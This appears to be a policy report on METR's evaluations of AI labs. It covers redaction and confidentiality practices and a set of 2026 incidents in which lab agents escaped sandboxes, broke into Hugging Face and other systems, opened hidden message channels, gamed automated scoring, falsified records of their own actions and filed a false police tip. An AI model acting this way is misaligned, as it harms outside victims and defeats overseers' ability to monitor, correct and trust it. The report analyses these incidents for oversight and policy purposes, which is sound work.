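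Former OpenAI staff may still own shares in the company that they can't freely sell, so a panel that admits them should ask about their equity as well as their employer. The same question arises for outside evaluators who hire from labs, and METR has a conflict-of-interest policy for its own staff. An adviser who can't sell their shares could give them away, as Hendrycks did, but few people can afford to.

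## METR's Frontier Risk Report: a public report from four companies' private evidence

METR takes no payment from AI companies, so it avoids the kind of tie that Epoch had to OpenAI. But it depends on them for access to their unreleased models and internal records. On 19 May 2026 it published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using in-house. The companies decided which of their confidential information METR could publish, but they had no veto over the report.

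### How METR turned private answers into a public report

Evaluators often test a single model shortly before its release. METR argued in January 2025 that this was not enough, because models can be dangerous before their public release (METR, *Updates*). METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for that autumn sets out a plan for an industry-wide assessment of the near-term risk of losing control of AI. The resulting pilot examined companies instead of particular models, and METR designed it to be repeated. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped structure the pilot and negotiate its agreements.

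The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Each also shared private information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), companies also told it privately about incidents in which agents had misbehaved. METR combined this evidence with its own tests, published documents and the results of David Rein's three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitoring, some of which it had not discussed before.

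METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of the non-public facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report after these decisions. A week before publication, it sent the companies an unfinished draft to notify them, without asking for their approval. It made minor edits in response, to correct errors or add information. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

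This procedure lets a company control which facts METR publishes, but not what METR concludes. This is sensible, because a company may have good reason to hide a training method but has no comparable reason to control an evaluator's judgment of its risks. Facts and conclusions are hard to separate completely, though, because readers have to trust METR's conclusion when the facts behind it are withheld.

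METR could sometimes publish a sensitive fact by stating it in general terms. For example, it thought that companies can monitor their agents partly because none of the four companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR calls this point crucial, and it depends on how the companies build their models, which outsiders can't examine. But a statement that is true of all four companies reveals little about any one of them, so the companies probably found it easier to approve.

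### Silent exit and the other limits METR admits

METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability". A company could leave the pilot silently and for any reason until it approved the release of any of its non-public information. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships with companies influenced this choice. The option probably helped persuade cautious legal departments, because a company could join without risking headlines about why it had left.

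Silent exit is a problem because the companies with the worst results have the most reason to leave. Suppose five companies join, and one learns from its private report that its monitoring hardly works. If it leaves, the public report describes only the other four, and the industry looks safer than it is. Nothing indicates that this happened in 2026, but readers would find it very hard to notice if it had. The option to leave also gave companies leverage over redactions, because they still had it when METR first asked what it could publish. METR would have known this even if nobody mentioned it.

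Companies could remove any non-public information about themselves or have METR make it anonymous. METR mentioned a redaction in the text only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. It admits that companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it didn't mention these removals in the report. The published case for those claims is therefore somewhat weaker than it could have been.

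METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful editor would cut most such claims from any report, but METR lists these decisions among the effects of its relationships with the companies. It might therefore have kept a similar claim about a company whose cooperation it didn't need.

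METR also tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. As with Gladstone's report, this means that companies get little credit for being careful or blame for being careless. An official who needs to tell them apart would have to ask the companies, and could start by requesting the private reports. The EU's AI Office might be able to demand those reports.

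One reader commented on METR's summary of the report: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This is true of access, since METR can't test an internal model without the company's help. It is less clearly true of credibility, because a company that wants governments to believe its safety claims needs someone outside to support them, and METR's support would help little if readers thought METR was lenient.

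### What readers can infer from the redaction summary statement

In a one-sentence redaction summary statement published with the report, METR says that no company had redacted further information important to METR's conclusions, except where noted otherwise in the report.

Suppose METR knew of ten incidents in which an agent had hidden evidence from its users, and companies redacted six of them. If METR thought the other four were enough to support its conclusion, it could issue the statement without qualification. If the conclusion depended on a redacted incident, METR would have to say so. Readers can therefore infer that METR doesn't think the unmentioned redactions matter to its conclusions, but the companies may still have removed a lot of material, and some of it may be interesting.

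METR judged importance by its own question of whether agents could start an unauthorised operation and keep it running. An official drafting rules on incident reporting might care a great deal about the six missing incidents. The statement also covers only what METR saw, so it doesn't account for any incidents that a company never told METR about.

The statement is still useful because some people could expose it if it were false. METR's researchers know what the companies removed, each company knows what it removed itself, and a future investigator could compare the private reports with the public one. A dishonest statement would be a considerable risk for an organisation whose influence depends on its reputation.

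Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She thinks much of the talk about outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" labs is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims that someone could cleanly prove or disprove. The Frontier Risk Report also relies on some opaque judgement, because readers can't see how METR decides what is important. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

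### From the first pilots to the GPT-5 report

METR had much less freedom when it started. In March 2023, when it was still ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, it reported on tests of early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It became a separate organisation that December. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the early work was all under NDA, and the team had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. The labs could therefore have kept an alarming finding from the public. Nobody formally expected the results to influence whether the labs released the models. The team could not retrain GPT-4 to bring out hidden abilities, and it never had the final version. METR later asked people not to say that it had audited either model.

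By August 2025, when METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5, it was publishing long evaluations under its own name, but OpenAI reviewed the text first. METR had asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", with questions about assumptions that outsiders could not check. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for that summer says the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

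Lucas Sato of METR said in a LessWrong comment that the redactions covered details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August, six days before publication. He said that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. Many redacted documents come with less explanation than this, but the checklist was part of the evidence that METR's other results could be trusted, so readers had to rely on a summary for some of that evidence.

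METR doesn't need permission to test a model that the public can download. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR wrote only three of them without the developer's involvement, all about models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR could write most freely about these two developers, but it knew the least about their internal practices.

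### Four criteria for judging a redaction

In August 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a draft report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage the company's work or help to cause a catastrophe. METR received the text with and without redactions, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on both the argument and the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used four criteria:

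- Scope: what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gave in public.
- Balance: whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any redaction bears on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had removed details of how it filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed from one another, and where its internal research stood. It marked each gap in the text, and METR confirmed this, so readers could trust that the unmarked passages were complete. METR found only one group of redactions material to its assessment: estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. METR agreed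 that the details should stay secret but recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power.

Anthropic also completed a version of the assurance checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check for misrepresentations. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. METR interviewed only one person before publishing and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check. The method could work well with more people, because a company that gave false answers would need many employees to repeat them.

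METR's follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning from the people who monitor it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage.

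METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), concerned Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought publishing any of the five passages would have had some disadvantage for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little disadvantage. METR also noted that one of the four passages labelled as intellectual property contained only commercially sensitive information.

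Readers of the March review were missing much more than five passages. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions, and METR did not assess whether each answer should have been public. METR marked some objections as resolved by private correspondence. For example, it had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models had. METR withdrew that objection after Anthropic explained part of the cause, but readers were not told the explanation.

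By May 2026, METR was reviewing a text that had no redactions to judge. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the section relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal monitoring and the full staff survey behind one of its main claims. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left this evidence out. A company can avoid redactions by keeping sensitive material out of the draft, so a text with no redactions may be no more open than one with several.

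The survey also shows why an outsider should see such evidence. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met a threshold for replacing a junior researcher. In correspondence with METR, it disclosed that one participant had never directly answered the question, even after a follow-up. Readers could not have known this from the published sentence, which METR called inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct.

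The redaction summary statement in the Frontier Risk Report comes closest to the criterion of materiality, which is whether the missing information matters to the report's conclusions. Readers can't learn from it whether the companies had good reasons for their redactions or struck a fair balance. METR could reasonably have found a redaction unjustified but immaterial and still issued the statement.

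### Vetoes that nobody used

Anthropic checked all three of METR's reviews of its reports before publication, under a mutual NDA. In the two 2026 reviews, METR disclosed that Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic made no changes to the October 2025 and May 2026 reviews. In the March 2026 review, METR rephrased one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training between two models. METR said it wanted future agreements to let companies redact reviews but not veto them.

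The veto was less dangerous than it sounds, because Anthropic let METR say publicly that each of the 2026 reviews was under way. If Anthropic had blocked one, people would have noticed that it never appeared. The Frontier Risk Report gave companies less power over the final text, but the public had no such way to notice if a company silently withdrew. Anthropic also let METR publish a fairly critical review in May. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to show this and relied substantially on outside evidence instead.

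METR's freedom to publish did not increase steadily. In June 2026, a month after the Frontier Risk Report, it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR (2026) said there was an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that METR had not changed any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

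For that evaluation, OpenAI had updated some of its answers to the questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report. OpenAI could therefore have blocked a conclusion based on those answers in June, although it had no right to approve METR's conclusions in May. How independent an evaluation is depends on the agreement behind it, not only on who wrote it. The terms have kept changing. In October, for instance, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access.

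### How METR keeps the companies' secrets

Companies would be unlikely to share this much with METR if they expected it to leak. METR's confidentiality policy has six levels, from public to internally siloed. They apply to information about models, METR's relationships with labs, its policy work and its funding. Staff label documents and chat channels with their level so that nobody has to remember how confidential each one is.

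At the strictest level, only the researchers evaluating a non-public model know what it can do, when it will be tested and which company made it. Only they can run the model or read its output, and they work from a secret copy of METR's code. The animal codenames also hide the developer's name, so METR usually calls the maker of "playful-panda" the playful-panda lab. METR also separates some sensitive policy projects from the rest of the organisation in this way.

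New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. In its policy, METR warns them about small slips, such as putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on the screen outside a meeting room. It logs slips and near misses and reviews them.

An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A company's lawyers could fairly cite both incidents as reasons to give METR less access.

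### What METR's staff can tell an official or a panel

METR's staff can't comment on labs based on non-public information, even when they know the answer to a question. If a senator's aide asks whether any company has a model that can break into a bank without human help, a METR researcher who tested such a model last week can't say yes. She can still describe published results, including METR's own comparisons of one lab's model with another's, or explain which tests would reveal the ability.

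She also has to be careful about confirming that METR lacks access to something. METR's policy lists this as an easy mistake because it reveals information by exclusion. If she says that METR doesn't have the newest models from three companies but declines to comment on a fourth, the aide can guess which company's model METR is testing. So she has to decline to comment on all four, even though three of the answers would be harmless on their own. METR gives its staff standard responses to sensitive questions, which make such refusals less revealing.

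METR's published rule makes no exception for closed meetings. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Cotra was due to address senators in private on 16 September 2026. Senators at such a briefing can ask a METR researcher for more candid judgements than she might give in public, but she would still need permission to reveal what a company told METR in confidence.

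A METR researcher who helps write an expert panel's report is in a similar position. She can direct the other writers to the Frontier Risk Report, but she can't tell them what the companies removed from it. Even hinting that the private versions are more worrying would break the rule, because it would be a comment based on non-public information.

The Frontier Risk Report, as an official communication, could make the sweeping statements about labs that METR's staff avoid in conversation. Once a company had approved a fact for publication, staff could also repeat it to anyone informally. But the material that companies redacted in the spring was still confidential when METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, after METR had also investigated the Hugging Face attack. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told the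 senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". Some of what METR has observed will stay secret unless a company releases it or a committee compels an answer.

This frustrates officials, but a looser rule could easily leave them worse off, since companies would probably tell METR less. It would be better for companies to agree in advance that METR may pass certain facts to a named government body that can keep them confidential. METR already gives technical help to one such body, the European AI Office.

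### Funding and conflicts of interest

Donations provide most of METR's funding. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, accepts no payment for its evaluations, and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from its contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it is unlikely to need a lab's money soon.

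METR accepts significant free use of the companies' models for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. It could presumably pay for much of this if a company began to charge, but it has no comparable substitute for access to unreleased models, which only their developers can grant. Consistent with this, METR attributes the leniency it admits in the Frontier Risk Report to the need for good relationships, not to money.

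Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in the assessments they affect. This is more useful to readers than a separate register like the one the British government kept for Hogarth, because the conflict appears next to the judgement it may have influenced.

Staff members' past employment at labs is harder to deal with. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and its technical staff now includes Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI after complaining about its research. Such people may go easy on former colleagues or be unusually hard on a company they left unhappily, and readers can't easily tell which. But METR would have trouble doing its work without people who know how labs operate.

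The ban on donations from lab employees also doesn't cover people who made their money at a technology company and then left. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, is a former chief executive of Google, one of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report. METR names the foundation on its website, so readers can at least take the connection into account.

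## The agent incidents of 2026: who knew, and when governments were told

METR's Frontier Risk Report could describe incidents at the four companies only with facts that those companies had agreed to release. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in first, so OpenAI could not decide whether it became public. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all admitted, in some cases months afterwards, that their models had entered other organisations' systems.

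### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to contain them. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion and stopped it. According to The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Hugging Face suspected something unusual and reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who was behind it. It told the public on 16 July.

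The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, five days after that disclosure. It could not have been hiding an attack it had not noticed, but a duty to report would not have helped either, since a lab can report only what it detects. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

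The attack was also wider than the first announcements suggested. By 28 July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, listed four more platforms the agents had breached.

### Irregular and its four clients

Irregular is a start-up that runs cybersecurity tests for AI labs. In May 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real systems during its tests. The labs believed the test machines were cut off from the internet, and the models had been told the same, but a set-up mistake left the machines connected. Irregular said that the breaches by all four companies' models were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July (Constantin 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

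The companies then made their incidents public one at a time. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins on 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Meta followed on 5 August, and OpenAI had acknowledged a case by 7 August. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked.

Constantin argues that the incidents were substantially one problem at one supplier. This is a fair correction, because the separate announcements made it look as if four labs had lost control of four models. But the supplier's mistake doesn't explain everything the models did once they were online. Anthropic's model, for example, uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and Anthropic said the model had gone to "extensive lengths" to do it.

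Irregular could have corrected the impression much sooner. On or before 7 August, Martin asked the company whether any other clients had experienced the problem, as reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and they could not "go into further details". Irregular later said it had already told Google by then.

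Irregular's contracts with the labs do not appear to be public, so outsiders don't know exactly what it owed each lab. A testing firm normally promises to keep each client's information confidential, including from the client's competitors. If Irregular had told Meta that Anthropic's model had broken into three companies, it would probably have violated its agreement with Anthropic. But the faulty set-up was Irregular's own, so it could have warned every client that a test environment had been online by mistake, and asked them to check their records, without mentioning another lab's model. It is unclear when Irregular discovered the mistake, or whether it warned all four labs on the same day.

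Telling a regulator would have been harder. California's duty to report incidents falls on developers, not on the contractors who test their models. Irregular could have gone to the police, because entering a company's computers without permission may be a crime. But prosecutors would have trouble proving intent when a model did it unprompted. The federal trade secret immunity is written for individuals, so a company like Irregular could not safely rely on it. A lab might also have sued for breach of contract, but courts are reluctant to enforce a promise to conceal a crime, so the legal risk was probably modest. The commercial risk was much larger, because Irregular would have been reporting four clients and its own mistake.

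Neither Irregular nor the three labs that had disclosed cases by then answered Martin's question about whether law enforcement had contacted them.

### Incidents that came out in the autumn

*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists many of the announcements that followed. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) adds one that OpenAI seems to have known about for months.

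| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board | May | Early September | Published findings about the wiki |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics | 18 June | 24 September | The prime minister announced it |
| Agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried to hack a US Education Department website | Date not given | 25 September | Transluce, an AI evaluator, reported it |
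| Claude sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | October | Anthropic disclosed it |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Australian breach after a call with Sam Altman, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The portal held only aggregate data on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not reached any personal information. Even so, fourteen weeks is a long time for a government not to know that an outside agent has been in its systems. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

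On the day Transluce reported its finding, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with several American government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI said the agents had read publicly available information and that it had found no evidence of a compromise. Transluce had reported an attempted hack, which failed. If Transluce correctly identified the agents, an outsider had found a more serious case than those OpenAI disclosed that day. OpenAI's review was still under way, so it may not have found that case yet.

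In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip through a police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the tip had ended up as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". This tip did little harm, but a false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. Only the police can prevent that, so they needed to know about the tip as soon as Anthropic did.

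In one case a government knew first because it was running the test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in early August that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had created fake online personas and planted malicious code in a real software project during an evaluation with internet access. The institute could publish this without waiting for a lab to notice the incident and decide to disclose it.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

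On 28 July METR published a proposal for companies to log incidents like these systematically and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones, The Decoder reported. The next day METR reached an agreement with OpenAI to study the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI, which was already investigating the attack, brought METR in voluntarily.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt joined from Redwood Research under contract. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

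They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to exchange messages. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scoring. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of about 1,300 records contained small falsified passages.

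The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI added one of the seven, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. That question is legitimate, and the impossible tasks suggest that the test did contribute, but it is also the question most likely to produce a mitigating answer.

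OpenAI let METR describe the general scope and terms of the work, and could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the authors paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also gave feedback that went beyond redactions, and the authors changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They stand by their conclusions, but say they worried that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their editorial decisions.

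METR's evidence improved a good deal as its work went on. It had planned two days at OpenAI's offices and spent six, over three visits. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, which made them a poor sample for studying agents that had exchanged messages without attacking anyone. After METR described the gaps in its draft, OpenAI provided 1,196 records selected with a much simpler search. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, a good way to check whether OpenAI had left anything out. METR concluded that it had records of the vast majority of the relevant activity.

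Several important matters remained out of reach:

- OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- The authors could not question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted it, and that its own researchers could not use it either.
- They had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each set of records.
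- They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.
- They did not check whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

The records were so long that the authors relied heavily on AI agents to read them, which they describe as often unreliable. Readers can still put considerable trust in the report's account of how the agents in the incident behaved during one week of July, but the report is not evidence that OpenAI responded well or disclosed every related incident.

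Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They said no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts like METR. This would fix the main weakness of METR's investigation, that OpenAI set the dates and the questions.

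### What Congress learned

Altman met lawmakers in late July. Kanchwala reports in *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'* that Altman conceded around that time that the agents might have hacked other systems. His admission was honest but gave little information, and members of Congress soon asked for more.

On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to OpenAI and also called for an explanation from Anthropic (Rozen, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, 2026). OpenAI replied on 2 September that it was building systems that could shut down a misbehaving model automatically, but it did not hand over the logs of the July attack (Constantin, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026). At that time, alerts went to human staff, who paused the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30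 minutes. About a week later, senators from both parties sent their own demands (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026).

By then, OpenAI had shown METR more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did. OpenAI may have worried that a congressional office would leak the records, or that the records would reveal how it trains its models. METR had accepted terms that protected OpenAI against both risks, and a committee would be less likely to accept them. Still, legislators knew less about the attack than METR, which could not tell them everything it had seen.

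Senator Josh Hawley invited Altman to testify on 30 September, and Altman declined. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. The short notice is a reasonable excuse for missing one hearing, but private meetings are a poor substitute because the answers are neither public nor under oath.

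Chris Painter, METR's president, testified under oath. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he described the 1,200 agents and their shared message board, and said the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating. He called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". This helped senators see that the break-in was a by-product of a large effort to cheat on a test. But METR's August report had already included the main facts, so OpenAI had already had the chance to redact them.

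Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried about unreported incidents. Painter could not fully reassure him, because METR had studied only one attack in depth and companies had told it about others in confidence. Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, recommended that Congress require evaluators to work inside the labs while models are being developed and used internally.

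### Which laws required a report

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. KQED concluded that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because it applies to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

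Nobody was hurt, and the damage was probably far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, but it is less certain that the exemption for evaluations applied. SB 53 exempts a model's deception of its developer from reporting only if it occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. METR found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, which a regulator could call deceiving the developer. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and that small experiments did not show the materially higher risk of catastrophe that the law requires. The state would have trouble winning that argument, but a cautious company might have reported the incident anyway.

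The 15-day deadline would have made little difference for Hugging Face, since OpenAI went public five days after the victim did. An OpenAI spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. A broader reporting duty would have mattered more for the break-ins during Irregular's tests and for the Australian portal. These incidents had real victims and went undisclosed for a long time, but apparently involved nothing that SB 53 counts as critical. Even with a broader duty, a report to the state would not have informed the public.

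New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but its duties do not apply until January 2027.

The EU had the broadest reporting duty in force. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Signatories to the code of practice, including OpenAI, have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. A break-in at Hugging Face could well count as one, particularly if the agents reached personal data.

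OpenAI might invoke the act's disputed exemption for testing before release. That argument is stronger for the unreleased model that did most of the damage than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part but which OpenAI distinguished from its pre-release model. It is not publicly known whether any of the companies filed such a report in time. The Commission's power to fine them for not doing so began only on 2 August, after the Hugging Face attack and the May break-ins. Its later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that any earlier reports did not answer its main questions.

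### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a private group, filed the first suit on 29 September. The group alleges that OpenAI broke California's law against unauthorised access to computers, and wants a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

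California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. As of early December, there appears to have been no ruling.

Both suits could produce information, because parties to an American lawsuit can normally demand relevant documents from each other. The state may eventually obtain the logs that OpenAI did not send to Congress. But a judge can order lawyers to keep such documents secret, and a settlement could end the case before anyone uses them in open court.

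At the September hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that existing laws on negligence and defective products might apply to incidents like these. Criminal law fits less well, because hacking offences usually require proof of what a person intended. He suggested strict liability when an agent injures someone or damages critical infrastructure, which means the company would pay for the harm even if it had been careful. Hawley planned a bill to make developers liable for reckless design. Liability gives labs a reason to prevent incidents, but it may also make them slower to admit one, because an early admission can help the other side in court. Congress could reduce that problem by also setting a firm deadline for reporting incidents and a penalty for missing it.

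### Reasons for waiting, and who bears the cost

A lab has good reason to investigate before it makes a detailed statement, because a company that had to explain everything within a day would often get it wrong. OpenAI first said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. METR, with more time and far more records, found that the agents were mostly trying to work out how the scoring worked. METR also revised its own account substantially after each visit.

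Security is another reason. The agents had found a previously unknown flaw in the service OpenAI used to fetch software, and publishing details before anyone fixed it could have helped criminals.

But both are reasons for keeping the first announcement short. A victim needs to know that someone has entered its systems, roughly when, and which passwords to change. The lab can tell the victim this privately, without publishing the flaw and before it understands why the agents acted as they did. Anthropic did something like this in July when it contacted the organisations its models had broken into but kept their names out of its public statement. Labs could also send governments a short confidential notice and follow it with the full account later.

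The people harmed by a delay usually have no say in it. Hugging Face had to deal with an unknown attacker, Australian officials did not know for 14 weeks that they had an intrusion to explain, and other users of a faulty test environment cannot check for damage if they haven't heard about the fault. Delay is easiest to defend while a lab is still finding out what happened or fixing a weakness. Neither reason seems to justify Google's seven weeks of public silence about a mistake in Irregular's tests that Anthropic had already described publicly.

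## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, a stage of development that outside evaluators seldom saw. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the attack, because the trouble began much earlier. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside the companies with "employee-equivalent access". By mid-November, Anthropic had let in six people from METR, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo. Anthropic came much closer to Apollo's standard than OpenAI did, but it removed most of the best evidence from a report that METR published that month.

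### The promises of September 2026

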